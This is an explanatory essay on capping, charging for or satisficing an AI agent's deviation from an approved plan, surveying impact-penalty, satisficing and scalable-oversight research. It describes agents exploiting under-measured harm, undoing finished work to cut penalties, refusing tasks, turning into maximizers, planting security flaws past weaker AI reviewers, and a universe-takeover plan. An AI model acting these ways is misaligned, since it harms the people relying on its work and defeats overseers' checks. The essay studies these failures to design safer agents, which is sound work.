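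A rough measure can still work for Google because developers don't choose which faults a bad release causes, so over many releases the harm per failed request may stay close to some average. Developers also know that a privacy leak is worse than a missing picture, even if the monitoring software counts them equally. A maximizer, however, chooses its departures by reward alone.

Suppose two possible departures each count as 1 unit. The first saves 10 minutes and causes 1 point of harm, while the second saves 11 minutes and causes 6. A maximizer allowed one unit takes the second, because its reward depends on the minutes saved but not on the harm. The ledger would show 1 unit in either case.

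The effect grows when there are more departures to choose from. Suppose there are 100 possible departures that each count as 1 unit, ninety like the first one above and ten like the second. The average harm is 1.5, so a supervisor who checked a random sample might expect 10 units of deviation to cause a total harm of about 15. A maximizer with 10 units takes the ten most harmful departures, which cause a total harm of 60. It saves 110 minutes, whereas ten random departures would save 101 on average.

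This depends on harmful departures saving more time than others. If the hidden harm were unrelated to the time saved, choosing by time saved would do no more harm on average than choosing at random. But the two often go together. Skipping a backup saves time because it removes a protection, and a large change to a system tends to both save more time and break more than a small one. An accurate measure counts such departures as more units, which discourages the agent from choosing them. If the measure misses the harm, the departure saves just as much time but uses less of the allowance, so the agent has more reason to choose it.

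Ordinary software has gaps of this kind. Google warns that engineers who measure a search service's response time only at the server can miss delays caused by JavaScript, the code that runs in the user's browser. A developer trying to get the most out of an error budget based on that measure could move slow work into the browser, where the delay would not count even though users would wait just as long. The ledger of Zhang and colleagues also often recorded too little harm, even though no agent in their simulation was looking for steps whose harm would be under-recorded.

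### Optimizing an incomplete objective

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove how bad the results can get when an optimizer ignores something people care about. Their model describes the world as a list of numbers called attributes, one for each thing that matters to a person. More of any attribute is better for the person, but limited resources prevent all of them from rising together. A robot receives a *proxy*, an objective that rises with some attributes and leaves out at least one. The robot then keeps changing the world to raise the proxy, which either reaches its maximum or rises without limit.

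If this process settles at a final state, every ignored attribute ends at its lowest possible value. If one were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it and use the freed resources to raise an attribute that isn't ignored.

The main theorem is about the person's utility, meaning how good the state of the world is for them overall. For any level of utility, however low, the robot eventually pushes the person down to that level or below if an ignored attribute can fall far enough. The theorem assumes that if the world moves far enough in any direction, it becomes either impossible or bad for the person. (Formally, for every utility level, the feasible states with at least that utility must form a compact set.) Under some further technical conditions, this assumption holds if each attribute yields less and less extra utility per unit of resources as it grows. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell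 also prove that the theorem fails without the assumption.

Their example is a system that recommends content online, with four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The person's utility is the sum of all four, and the sum of the attributes' squares can be at most 100. The designers reward only revenue and engagement quality.

The model has no deviation cap, but we can add one to the example. Suppose revenue and engagement each start at 1, diversity and well-being each start at 7, and none can go below 0. The cap limits how far diversity and well-being may each fall.

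| Permitted fall in diversity and in well-being | Revenue plus engagement | Diversity plus well-being | Person's utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 14 | 16 |
| 1 | 7.5 | 12 | 19.5 |
| 2 | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| 4 | 12.8 | 6 | 18.8 |
| 6 | 14 | 2 | 16 |
| 7 | 14.1 | 0 | 14.1 |

The robot uses the whole allowance in every row, because revenue plus engagement keeps rising. With a cap of 2, full use gives the person the best possible result. With a cap of 6, it leaves the person no better off than at the start, and with a cap of 7, it leaves them worse off. The theorem describes what eventually happens when a robot optimizes an incomplete objective and only the limits of the world constrain it, so it doesn't show that using up a small allowance is harmful.

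Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that every sufficiently small change that raises the proxy also raises the person's utility, under two conditions. The proxy must cover the attributes that currently give the person the most extra utility per unit of resources, and the robot must not lower any attribute unnecessarily. In the table, revenue and engagement are the right attributes to reward until all four reach 5, which happens at a cap of 2. After that the person should change the objective. The paper therefore proposes that people update the objective at regular intervals and limit how much the robot can change in between. A deviation allowance that resets after each review could serve as such a limit.

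However, the caps in the table cover exactly the attributes that the reward leaves out, and a real cap may miss some. If the cap lets diversity fall by 2 but doesn't cover well-being, the robot lets well-being fall to 0, and the person's utility is 17.2 instead of 20. The damage stops there because, in this example, pushing well-being below 0 would use resources instead of freeing them. If lowering well-being always freed resources, as the general model assumes, the person's utility could fall much further, and tightening the cap on diversity would not prevent that. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that the problem disappears if the robot keeps every ignored attribute constant, but they concede that this is hard for a large and unknown set of attributes.

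The risk also depends on how capable the executor is. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, give conditions under which a capable enough agent pursuing virtually any fixed objective that rewards only outcomes causes a catastrophe. Under the same conditions, random or simple behavior is safe, and limiting the agent's capability by the right amount produces valuable results. A coding agent that acted at random on an energy grid's software would struggle to get even one change accepted. Their result is about limiting capability, not capping deviation, but a similar concern applies to caps. A weak executor may use its whole allowance for years without finding the departures that the measure underprices, so its record would be poor evidence that a more capable successor could safely use the same allowance.

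## Charging for deviation instead of capping it

A designer who doesn't want the executor to use 3 units of deviation to save 4 minutes can subtract a penalty from its reward for each unit. Suppose the penalty is 3 minutes per unit. Departure D saves 4 minutes but incurs a 9-minute penalty, so the executor leaves it out. C saves 15 minutes and incurs the same penalty, so the executor still takes it. The executor takes A, B and C, which use 7 units and save 115 minutes.

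A charge of 3 minutes per unit of deviation in effect rewards the executor for leaving some of its allowance unused. If a unit of deviation does as much harm as losing 3 minutes, the executor and its supervisor want the same deviations. A cap of 10 can't achieve this, because it allows the first ten units without penalty and forbids any more, regardless of what each unit would accomplish.

The charge doesn't have to be exact. Any charge between 1.33 and 5 minutes per unit leads to the same choice, because D saves 1.33 minutes per unit and C saves 5.

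### Turner's two rules

Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher posting as TurnTrout (2020), in *How Low Should Fruit Hang Before We Pick It?*, compares a cap with a charge for an agent that chooses among a finite number of plans. Each plan has a utility u, which measures how well it achieves the agent's goal, and an impact I. The cap rule is to

maximize u subject to I ≤ R,

and the charge rule is to

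maximize u − I/R.

Under the cap rule, R is the largest impact the agent may have. Under the charge rule, each unit of impact subtracts 1/R units from the agent's utility, so a charge of 3 minutes per unit means that R is 1/3. Under both rules, the agent acts less cautiously as R grows.

Suppose a designer starts with a very high charge and lowers it gradually. A plan with more impact overtakes the current best plan when

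charge < (extra utility) / (extra impact),

where both extras are relative to the current best plan. The next plan to take over is the one with the highest ratio, so plans enter in order of their marginal return.

Turner illustrates this with a choice of one job from three. Mowing a lawn pays $20 for an hour, tending a garden pays $15 for an hour, and delivering newspapers pays $45 for four hours. Delivering newspapers averages $11.25 an hour, but someone who values their time at $10 an hour should still mow the lawn, because the three extra hours on newspapers bring in only $25 more, or $8.33 an hour. Tending the garden is never the best choice, because mowing pays more for the same time.

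In the five-departure example, the executor can combine departures freely, so it makes each one when the charge falls below the minutes saved per unit of deviation.

| Charge (minutes per unit) | Departures taken | Units used | Minutes saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 30 | None | 0 | 0 |
| 20 to 30 | A | 2 | 60 |
| 5 to 20 | A, B | 4 | 100 |
| 1.33 to 5 | A, B, C | 7 | 115 |
| 0.25 to 1.33 | A, B, C, D | 10 | 119 |
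| Below 0.25 | A, B, C, D, E | 14 | 120 |

Turner proves for both rules that once R is large enough, the agent picks the plan with the highest utility, as it would with no limit on impact. The last row is an example. A charge of 10 seconds per unit restrains this executor no more than a cap of 1,000 units would.

### Lowering the charge safely

Designers seldom know the right charge in advance. They could start with one so high that the agent does nothing, then lower it until the agent does something useful. *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* warns that this could be dangerous. The agent might do nothing for a million steps, and the next step might skip the useful range, if there is one, and land in the dangerous one.

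Turner's buffer criterion gives conditions under which a useful range exists and has a known minimum width. It assumes that utility runs from 0 to 1. The designer decides which plans would be good enough ("reasonable") and which would be catastrophic, and then checks whether

(smallest catastrophic impact / largest reasonable impact) × (utility of best reasonable plan − utility of worst reasonable plan) ≥ 1 + α,

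where α is a positive number. If so, the R at which a catastrophic plan could first become the agent's choice is at least 1 + α times the R by which a good enough plan has become its choice.

Suppose reasonable plans have an impact of at most 1, catastrophes have an impact of at least 10, and the best reasonable plan has 0.3 more utility than the worst reasonable plan. If the charge per unit of impact is below 0.3, the best reasonable plan loses less than 0.3 to it and so beats every plan that isn't good enough. If the charge is above 0.1, a catastrophic plan loses more than 1 to it, which is more than any plan can gain, so the agent would rather do nothing. Charges between 0.1 and 0.3 are therefore both useful and safe. The top of this range is 3 times the bottom, which is the ratio of the two impacts (10) multiplied by the difference in utility (0.3).

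The designer can use this to decide how much to lower the charge at each step. Halving the charge each time can't skip a range whose top is 3 times its bottom, but subtracting a fixed amount can. For example, subtracting 0.25 could take the charge from 0.31 straight to 0.06.

A more careful version of the criterion compares catastrophes with reasonable plans instead of with doing nothing. If the worst reasonable plan has a utility of 0.4, a catastrophe can improve on it by at most 0.6 and has at least 9 more units of impact. Any charge above 0.067 per unit (0.6/9) then rules catastrophes out, and the safe range of charges widens to a factor of 4.5.

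The criterion depends on an impact measure that assigns every catastrophe a much higher impact than any reasonable plan. Turner accepts that people would have to estimate the ratio between these impacts informally. If the measure scores one catastrophe too low, the true ratio could be 2 instead of 10, and the guarantee would no longer hold. The criterion also gives the width of the safe range but not a safe starting point. A team that arbitrarily started at R = 1 might already be past the safe range, so Turner suggests starting with R equal to the impact of making one paperclip.

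### A departure that saves 500 minutes

Suppose there were a sixth departure, F, that saved 500 minutes and used 40 units. A charge of 3 minutes per unit would deduct 120 minutes from the 500 that F adds to the executor's reward. The executor would therefore take F along with A, B and C, using 47 units and saving 615 minutes in total. Under a cap of 10 units, it could not take F.

In a comment on Turner's post, Donald Hobson objects to charges by imagining a plan with an impact of 10⁵⁰ and a utility of 10¹⁰⁰⁰. The plan's utility would far exceed the charge for its impact, but Hobson wouldn't want anyone to run it, since it probably involves taking over the universe. He concludes that a constraint is better than a scaling factor.

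Turner replies that utility is bounded between 0 and 1, and that an agent that meets the buffer criterion is fine. He also says there are good theoretical reasons to avoid constraints, but he doesn't give them in the reply.

Bounding the utility does help, because a charge on a bounded utility also caps deviation. If no plan can gain more than 1 over doing nothing, an executor charged 1/R per unit of deviation will never use more than R units, because the charge would exceed anything it could gain.

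But the built-in cap can be very loose. The reward in the example is bounded, since all six departures save 620 minutes in total. Dividing every reward and charge by 620 puts utility on a scale from 0 to 1 and changes none of the executor's choices. At a charge of 3 minutes per unit, the built-in cap is 620 / 3, or about 207 units, and F fits well within it.

Turner's reply therefore depends mainly on the buffer criterion, which the example doesn't meet. Suppose the supervisor wants to save at least 105 minutes and considers 40 units a catastrophe. A, B and C save 115 minutes with 7 units, so the left side of the criterion is 40/7 × 10/620, or about 0.09, when it should be above 1. No charge gives the supervisor what they want here. F saves 12.5 minutes per unit, more than C does, so any charge low enough for the executor to choose C also leads it to choose F. As the charge falls, the executor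 goes from A and B, with 4 units, directly to A, B and F, with 44. Any cap from 7 units to just under 40 would give the supervisor what they want. Turner acknowledges in the same reply that the buffer criterion is simpler for caps, because only the ratio of impacts matters.

Hobson's plan would also fail the criterion if the designer merely rescaled utility so that the plan scored 1. Every ordinary plan would then score close to 0, and the difference between a good one and a bad one would be far too small.

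A reward that levels off solves the problem. *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* recommends a bounded goal whose maximum is not too hard to approach, so that the AI won't accept a large penalty for a large gain. If the designer counts at most 120 minutes of savings, F adds only 5 counted minutes to the savings from A, B and C, and the executor won't accept a 120-minute penalty for it. Turner's reply works for a reward like this, but the designer has to know roughly how much the task needs.

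Hobson is right about the example if F is a bad idea. If every unit really does 3 minutes of harm, F is worth 380 minutes to the supervisor, and the cap loses them. But a designer who chose 3 minutes was probably thinking of departures that use 2 to 4 units, and the harm of a departure may grow faster than its size. A claimed saving of 500 minutes, when nothing else saves more than 60, may also come from a mistake or a loophole in the reward.

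The underlying difficulty is that a charge doesn't fix the amount of deviation. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) point out in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* that a penalty weight can be read as the multiplier on an implied constraint (the shadow price of a cap). A charge of 3 gave the same result as a cap of 7 before F was available, but gives the same result as a cap of 47 now that it is. The designer didn't change anything and might not know that F exists.

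### Using a cap and a charge together

A designer can use both by charging 3 minutes per unit and forbidding more than 10 units in any run.

| Rule | Departures taken | Units used | Minutes saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cap or charge | A, B, C, D, E, F | 54 | 620 |
| Cap of 10 | A, B, C, D | 10 | 119 |
| Charge of 3 | A, B, C, F | 47 | 615 |
| Cap of 10 and charge of 3 | A, B, C | 7 | 115 |

The executor doesn't take D because of the charge, or F because of the cap, and it finishes with 3 units of slack. If a surprise such as the missing file comes up, it can still give up 9 minutes' worth of reward to make a repair that saves 30 minutes.

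The executor doesn't have to give up F either. It can ask the supervisor to approve F, and once F is part of the plan, it no longer counts as a departure. The charge then determines the small decisions and a person makes the large ones, which seems right when the designer trusts the charge only for small departures.

However, the cap must apply to each run. If it applied only to the average, an executor facing the same charge would take A and B in every run and F in 15 percent of runs. It would average exactly 10 units, but the runs that included F would use 44.

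### How charges misfire

A charge gives the executor a reason to lower measured deviation at every level, including levels nobody minds. This causes most of the known problems with charges.

Penalizing deviation may lead the agent to refuse the task, because completing the task is itself a deviation if the designer measures from what would have happened if the agent had done nothing. Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) warn in *AI Safety Gridworlds* that an agent with this baseline may avoid pursuing its objective when the default outcome is undesirable.

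Lindner and colleagues expect the problem to be worse in chaotic environments, where any action changes countless details, and for agents that predict those details well. A high penalty then stops the agent from doing anything, while one low enough to let it act may also allow real damage, because the measure doesn't distinguish damage from chaotic change.

An agent may also complete the task and then undo it. In one environment in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018), an agent earns a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it falls off the end and breaks. The vase would have broken without the agent, so an intact vase counts as a deviation and the agent keeps being penalized for it. In the experiments, agents with this kind of penalty collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt.

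Researchers call this offsetting. They can prevent it by comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment, so that the agent is penalized for an action once and can't recover the penalty later. But some offsetting is useful. Lindner and colleagues describe an agent that opens the front door to go shopping, which lets in wind that will knock over a vase unless the agent closes the door. If the agent is penalized for the broken vase when it opens the door, and closing the door doesn't reduce the penalty, then the penalty gives it no reason to close the door. They consider the problem unsolved and suggest separating the consequences of the task, which the agent should not undo, from the side effects of the steps it took to complete the task.

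Measuring deviation from an approved plan avoids part of this problem. Carrying out the plan then incurs no charge, so the charge gives the executor no reason to refuse the plan or undo its results. The problem returns when the executor departs from the plan. Suppose a migration agent repairs a broken configuration file that the plan didn't mention, and the tests pass. If the charge depends on how the final system differs from the planned one, the agent gains by breaking the file again after it has collected its reward. If the charge applies to each act, the agent keeps the repair but has no reason to delete the temporary account it opened to fix the file.

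A charge can also lead an agent to go to extremes to bring measured deviation down to zero. *Low impact*, an article in the online AI alignment reference work Arbital, considers an AI that has to cure cancer with the least possible impact. Once the AI has a cure, it can put all its remaining effort into reducing the measured impact, and the article lists offsetting among the foreseeable difficulties. With a charge of 3 minutes per unit, an executor would spend up to 3 minutes of the task's time to avoid one unit, which is reasonable. But if the reward doesn't count computing power or the supervisor's attention, the executor could run simulations all night or send forty questions to get rid of the last tenth of a unit. A cap creates no such incentive once the executor is safely below it.

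Charges also don't correct a bad measure. Lindner and colleagues give the example of an AI that runs a chemical plant and is charged for each kilogram of waste. The charge gives it a reason to choose the reaction with the least waste, even if that waste is mostly toxic and another reaction produces more waste, all of it harmless. Changing the size of the charge doesn't help, because a high charge shuts the plant down and a lower one still favors the toxic reaction. An executor with a cap would also ignore toxicity, but it would have no reason to prefer the toxic reaction as long as both fit within the cap. A charge on all change also discourages improvements. If the plant's AI found a free way to remove carbon dioxide from the air, it would be charged for doing so.

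### Adjusting the charge during use

Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, replace the fixed charge with one that changes as the agent works. At each step, the agent proposes several actions and scores how useful each would be. One of them is a cautious baseline, such as doing nothing. A panel of weaker AI overseers also scores every action. The deviation of an action is the total difference between the overseers' scores for it and their scores for the baseline, and the system picks the action with the highest

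usefulness − λ × deviation,

where λ is the charge. After the action, the system observes a loss between 0 and 1, for example 1 if the action broke a safety rule and 0 if it didn't. It then updates the charge:

new λ = old λ + η × (loss − α).

Here α is the average loss the designer will tolerate, and η sets the size of the adjustments. With α = 0.05 and η = 0.3, a violation raises the charge by 0.285 and a safe action lowers it by 0.015. Nineteen safe actions cancel one violation, so the charge stays level when one action in twenty is a violation.

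Overman and Bayati prove that after n actions the average loss is at most

α + ((λ* − λ₀)/η + 1) / n,

where λ₀ is the starting charge and λ* is a charge so high that the agent always picks the baseline. The charge can't rise much above λ*, because the baseline causes no loss and the charge then falls. Since every loss above the target raises the charge, a limit on the charge also limits the total excess loss. If λ* is 3 above the starting charge and η is 0.3, the average can exceed the target by at most 3.7 percentage points after 300 actions and 0.4 points after 3,000. The proof makes no assumption about how situations arise, and even an adversary could choose them.

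They tested the method on 300 real software problems. An agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three patches for each, and half the time it had a secret instruction to put a security flaw in the most thorough one. Ten reviewers built on Claude Haiku 4.5, a weaker model, each saw the patch and four random files. With a target of 5 percent, the system deployed a flawed patch for 5.0 percent of the problems and solved 14.3 percent of them. Always using the most minimal patch solved 12 percent with no planted flaws, while always using the most thorough one solved 29 percent and deployed flaws in 55 percent. The method met its target but lost most of the benefit of the more thorough patches.

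An adjustable charge has an advantage over a fixed one when conditions change. In a simulated world where an agent must avoid harming wildlife, there are fewer animals in winter. The agent with a fixed charge still waited for up to 33 steps in a row that season, while the agent with an adjustable charge waited for at most 12. The adjustable agent harmed 55 animals in winter and the fixed agent 19, which Overman and Bayati consider the correct trade-off because the adjustable agent also explored much more. Over whole runs with nearly equal violation rates, the adjustable agent earned a reward of 70, compared with 62 for the fixed agent.

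Overman and Bayati explain this result by saying that the agent spends its "violation budget" more efficiently, and the method brings back an allowance that the agent tends to use up. Whenever violations stay below the target, the charge falls until the agent takes more risks or has nothing to gain from them. In the software test, targets of 1, 5 and 10 percent produced violation rates of 1.3, 5.0 and 9.7 percent. The charge restrains each action, but over a long run the agent deviates about as much as the designer tolerates. The general update rule even lets the charge drop below zero, which would reward deviation, though Overman and Bayati stop it at zero in the software test.

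The guarantee requires a baseline that never causes a loss and a system that observes the loss after every action. Random errors and bounded delays in those observations weaken the guarantee only slightly, but consistent errors can leave a lasting excess loss. The guarantee also covers only the average loss. One disastrous action counts as a loss of at most 1, and nineteen harmless actions return the charge to its previous level. Overman and Bayati say their method is less suited to very rare catastrophes and should complement monitoring of individual actions. An agent with an adjustable charge therefore still needs something like a hard cap to stop F.

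## Satisficing: executors that stop at enough

A maximizer whose deviation is capped or penalized still looks for every deviation that brings a net gain. Some researchers think it is a mistake to build a maximizer at all. An executor that only had to do its job well enough would stop once it had done so, and would have no reason to use the rest of the deviation it was allowed.

In the 1950s, the economist and political scientist Herbert Simon argued that people seldom have the information or computing power to find the best option. Instead they *satisfice*, meaning they look through options until they find one that is good enough. In one of his examples, a house seller decides on an acceptable price and takes the first offer that meets it. Simon called the acceptable level an aspiration level, and expected it to rise when good options were easy to find and fall when they were scarce.

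A *satisficer* is an agent that accepts any option reaching a set level of reward. In a comment on Stuart Armstrong's LessWrong forum post *Defining a limited satisficer* (2015), the user Vaniver says a satisficer needs a measure of how good each option is, a threshold, and an order in which to consider the options. The agent takes the first option that reaches the threshold. The order can greatly affect how much of its deviation allowance the agent uses, because two options can both reach the threshold but use very different amounts of deviation.

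People usually think of small changes before large ones, because deviating further is usually more work and, like an employee who wants to go home, they would rather do less. Another comment on Armstrong's post points out that this reasoning assumes interfering with the world takes effort. If a program finds it about as easy to make ten paperclips and cause a disaster as to just make ten paperclips, it may do whichever its search happens to find first.

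In AI safety, "satisficer" can mean an executor whose reward stops rising at a target, or one that accepts any plan whose expected reward passes a threshold. In a related design, the executor's goal is to make the expected result match a stated value. How much of its allowed deviation an executor uses depends heavily on which of these designs it has.

### A reward that stops rising

Suppose an executor earns 1 point if it saves at least 90 minutes and nothing otherwise. It gains nothing by saving more than 90 minutes, but it is still a maximizer, because it maximizes the probability of saving at least 90.

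Arbital's *Mild optimization*, by the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, describes an AI whose utility is 1 if at least one car is pink and 0 otherwise. The AI prefers a 0.9999 probability of success to 0.999, just as the migration agent, already 99 percent sure of passing its tests, still gained from one more backup. Armstrong had made a similar point in *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011), where an AI with a bounded utility keeps recounting the paperclips it already has.

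Suppose a migration agent earns its point if at least one backup survives. Each backup fails independently 10 percent of the time and uses 2 units of deviation. The probability of earning the point is 0.9 with one backup, 0.99 with two and 0.999 with three. Under a cap of 10 units, an agent that maximizes this probability makes five backups and uses its whole allowance. The fifth backup uses 2 units to raise the probability from 0.9999 to 0.99999.

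A small penalty for each unit used fixes the problem in this example. If the penalty is 0.001 points per unit, each backup loses the agent 0.002 points, and the fourth would add only 0.0009. The agent therefore stops at three backups and leaves 4 units unused, but because of the penalty rather than the target.

### A threshold on expected reward

Armstrong's 2011 post uses a different definition. His satisficer wants paperclips, has a target of 9, and is content once it is 90 percent sure that it has made ten, because its expected number is then 9. Once the expectation is high enough, it has no reason to raise its probability of success from 0.999 to 0.9999. According to Arbital, a rule of this kind at least permits an agent to stop, but it doesn't exclude extremely optimized plans, because a plan with a 0.99999999 chance of success also passes a threshold of 0.95.

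In the five-departure example, suppose the threshold is 90 minutes and the cap is 10 units per run. The executor needs both A and B, since all the other departures together with A save only 80 minutes. Five sets are then good enough:

| Departures | Minutes saved | Units used |
|---|---|---|
| A, B | 100 | 4 |
| A, B, C | 115 | 7 |
| A, B, D | 104 | 7 |
| A, B, E | 101 | 8 |
| A, B, C, D | 119 | 10 |

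The threshold doesn't rank the acceptable sets. An executor that chose among them at random would use 7.2 units of deviation on average, and it would use the whole allowance in one run out of five. To get 4 units every time, the designer has to add a rule that the executor choose the acceptable set with the least deviation.

When an executor chooses at random, the amount of deviation it uses also depends on the size of the allowance. If the cap rises from 10 to 14, three more sets qualify and the average rises from 7.2 to 9 units, although 4 units are still enough for the same task. Each of C, D and E now appears in half of the acceptable sets. With a generous cap, an executor that chooses at random makes about half of the unnecessary departures it can find.

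The target matters as well. The next table keeps the cap at 10 units and changes only the threshold.

| Threshold (minutes) | Acceptable sets | Fewest units | Average with random choice | Most units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 15 | 2 | 6.8 | 10 |
| 90 | 5 | 4 | 7.2 | 10 |
| 110 | 2 | 7 | 8.5 | 10 |
| 118 | 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

At a target of 118 minutes, satisficing is the same as maximizing. Simon expected people to raise their aspirations when they met them easily. A supervisor who does the same with the executor's target will eventually reach the target in the last row.

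A satisficer is still clearly less likely than a maximizer to exploit errors in the measure of deviation. In the earlier example of 100 departures, a maximizer with 10 units picks the ten that each save 11 minutes and do 6 points of harm, because the others save only 10 minutes, though they do 1 point of harm. A satisficer with a threshold of 100 minutes can pick any ten, so a random choice does 15 points of harm on average instead of 60. Both use the whole allowance, but the satisficer has no reason to seek out the departures whose harm the measure understates. This advantage also shrinks as the target rises. A threshold of 105 minutes requires at least five harmful departures and 35 points of harm.

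An agent can meet a threshold on an expected value by gambling, a weakness that a bounded reward doesn't have. A comment on Armstrong's 2011 post gives an extreme example, a 10⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of making 10¹⁰¹ paperclips. The expected number is 10, which passes a target of 9, but the agent will almost certainly make none. Likewise, a single departure with a one-in-ten chance of saving 1,000 minutes would meet a 90-minute threshold but usually save nothing.

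### Aiming for a stated expectation

The SatisfIA project, led by Jobst Heitzig of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, goes further by designing agents that don't try to maximize anything or even reach a minimum amount of it. In the simplest version, the agent receives a number, called an aspiration, and must make the average total of some quantity equal that number. More of the quantity doesn't have to be better. It could be a temperature, or the number of apples in a kitchen.

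The agent decides what to do as follows:

1. It calculates the lowest and highest average totals it could still reach, both from where it is now and after each available action.
2. It gives each action its own aspiration. This is the current aspiration if the total is still within reach after the action, and otherwise the nearest total that is.
3. It picks one action whose aspiration is at or below the current one, and another whose aspiration is at or above it.
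4. It chooses between the two at random, with probabilities that make their aspirations average out to the current one.
5. It acts, observes the result, and moves its aspiration to the same relative position in the new range. An aspiration a quarter of the way up the old range ends up a quarter of the way up the new one.

If the agent predicts the effects of its actions correctly and the aspiration was within reach at the start, the average total equals the aspiration.

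Suppose an executor uses this rule to save 90 minutes on average under a cap of 10 units per run, and decides on the five departures in order. It can save 60 to 119 minutes in total if it takes A, but at most 59 if it skips A. It therefore takes A and aims to save 30 more minutes to reach 90.

Taking B would save 40 more minutes, which is too many, but without B the executor can save at most 19 more, which is too few. It takes B with probability 11/21, which makes the expected further saving 11/21 × 40 + 10/21 × 19 = 30 minutes. If it takes B, it skips everything else and finishes with 100 minutes saved and 4 units used. If it skips B, it has to take C and D, and it finishes with 79 minutes saved and 8 units used.

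On average, the executor saves 90 minutes and uses 5.9 units of deviation. That is less deviation than the random satisficer uses, but the executor saves less than 90 minutes in 48 percent of runs, and it deviates more in those runs than in the others. A target for minutes saved limits deviation only slightly. The executor could have reached the same average saving with an average of 3.5 units, by always taking A and taking B three times out of four. It could also have reached it using all 10 units in every run, by taking A, B, C and D in 71 percent of runs and C, D and E in the rest.

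The project addresses this by making deviation part of the aspiration. In *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation*, Dima, Fischer and colleagues (2024) let the user state acceptable averages for several quantities at once. One example is buying ten apples or oranges in total for at most one euro each. For an executor, the aspiration could be to average at least 90 minutes saved and at most 4 units of deviation used.

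With two quantities, the range of reachable totals becomes a region in a plane. Dima and colleagues approximate it with a triangle whose corners are the average results of three reference policies. At each step, the agent shifts and shrinks the set of acceptable totals, for each action it considers, until the set fits into that action's triangle. It then chooses randomly among the actions, with probabilities that keep the average total acceptable. The designer can use any rule to pick one of these actions from the full list, and the algorithm gives that action as much probability as the aspiration allows.

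This takes away the maximizer's reason to use the fourth unit, since an executor that averages 3.5 units fulfills the aspiration just as well. But a supervisor who knows that 4 units are enough could set the cap at 4, and even a maximizer would then stop after A and B. The problem is harder when the supervisor sets a cap of 10 to leave room for surprises. An aspiration to use at most 10 units permits the executor to use all of them. Like a cap on the average, it also limits only the average, so single runs can use more.

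Dima and colleagues therefore want to use the agent's freedom to make it safer. Usually only one or a few policies maximize a reward, but many fulfill an aspiration, so the agent can use a criterion of caution to choose among them. Simple criteria have worked badly so far. In one of SatisfIA's examples, an agent has a week to collect fourteen apples and can pick at most six a day. One criterion, meant to keep the agent's aspirations away from the extremes, made it pick six apples on each of the first two days. Another, meant to keep each day's harvest moderate, made it pick nothing on the first four days and six on each of the last two. Under both criteria, the agent looks only one step ahead.

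### Becoming or building a maximizer

Armstrong's 2011 post argues that a satisficer can't be trusted to remain one. Expected U, where U is what the agent values, is at least as high with a U-maximizer as with an otherwise equal U-satisficer, because the maximizer always makes the decision with the highest expected U and the satisficer sometimes doesn't. Armstrong makes an exception for cases where others punish the agent for being a maximizer. So if a satisficer has a good enough plan, turning itself into a maximizer that carries out the plan is good enough too. For an agent that can rewrite itself, this may also be easier than working out a complicated plan.

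The title says that satisficers *want* to become maximizers, but this argument shows only that they may. Several commenters raised this point, asking why a satisficer would change if it already expects to reach its target. Armstrong replies that becoming a maximizer would satisfy the target by itself, while staying a satisficer might not.

A commenter called BruceyB found a case in which it doesn't. Sally, a satisficer with a target of 9 paperclips, goes on a game show that begins with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets 8 paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her 9, and she gets 10 if she refuses. Sally knows that she would accept the 9, because it meets her target, so she expects (8 + 9)/2 = 8.5 paperclips. A maximizer would refuse the 9 and expect (8 + 10)/2 = 9. Sally can meet her target only by becoming a maximizer before the show starts.

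Another commenter replied that Sally could decide at the start to refuse the first offer and stick to that. This is right, but she would still be acting as a maximizer would, even though she hadn't rewritten herself. The example also depends on her target, since 9 is the highest average anyone can get in this game. With a target of 8.5, Sally could stay as she is. An executor with a threshold of 90 minutes, when 119 are available, can easily meet its target without maximizing.

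Arbital's version of the objection is that, at many points in an agent's reasoning, taking the highest-ranked solution is as easy as taking a random good one. This version doesn't require a game show or an agent that rewrites its own code. Suppose an executor that accepts any plan saving at least 90 minutes hands its schedule to a planning program and asks for the best plan within 10 units. The program returns A, B, C and D, which together save 119 minutes and use all 10 units. The executor accepts this plan because it meets the threshold.

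Arbital concludes that satisficing is reflectively consistent, because a satisficer approves of its own way of deciding, but not reflectively stable, because it approves of other ways too. In *not all non maximisers become maximisers* (2017), Armstrong denies that satisficers are even consistent, since in some situations, such as Sally's, they prefer to become maximizers.

If a satisficer builds or calls a maximizer, the effect on the allowance depends on what the cap covers. If the ledger also counts deviations by every program and agent that the executor builds or calls, total deviation is still at most 10 units, the same as if the executor had been a maximizer from the start. The supervisor loses only the slack the satisficer would have left. If the ledger counts only the executor's own acts, the maximizer it builds has no limit.

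### Keeping "enough" from meaning "as much as possible"

One reply is to put a ceiling on the reward as well as a floor. Armstrong's *doubly bounded satisficer* aims for an expected utility between two numbers. *Agents that don't become maximisers*, another of his posts from 2017, explains why the ceiling matters. With only a floor, raising the expected utility can never make an acceptable policy unacceptable, so maximizing is always allowed. A ceiling rules out policies whose expected utility is too high. Armstrong claims only that this design doesn't turn into a maximizer "directly", and he doesn't consider it useful as it stands.

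When an executor has an allowance for departures, a ceiling on reward can exclude the wrong ones. If the executor must save between 90 and 105 minutes, it can no longer take the fairly useful C, because A, B and C together save 115. It can still add D or E to A and B, since they save almost nothing. The acceptable sets use 4, 7 and 8 units of the allowance.

*Defining a limited satisficer* tries to spell out the intuitive idea of an agent that does its job and leaves everything else alone. Armstrong lists conditions for such an agent, whose goal is u. An agent with some other goal should gain little by reprogramming it or trading with it, and its existence should make little difference to that agent. It should give little help to an agent that maximizes u and little resistance to one that minimizes u. Finally, it should not have large impacts for low gains in utility, which is the condition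 that would exclude D.

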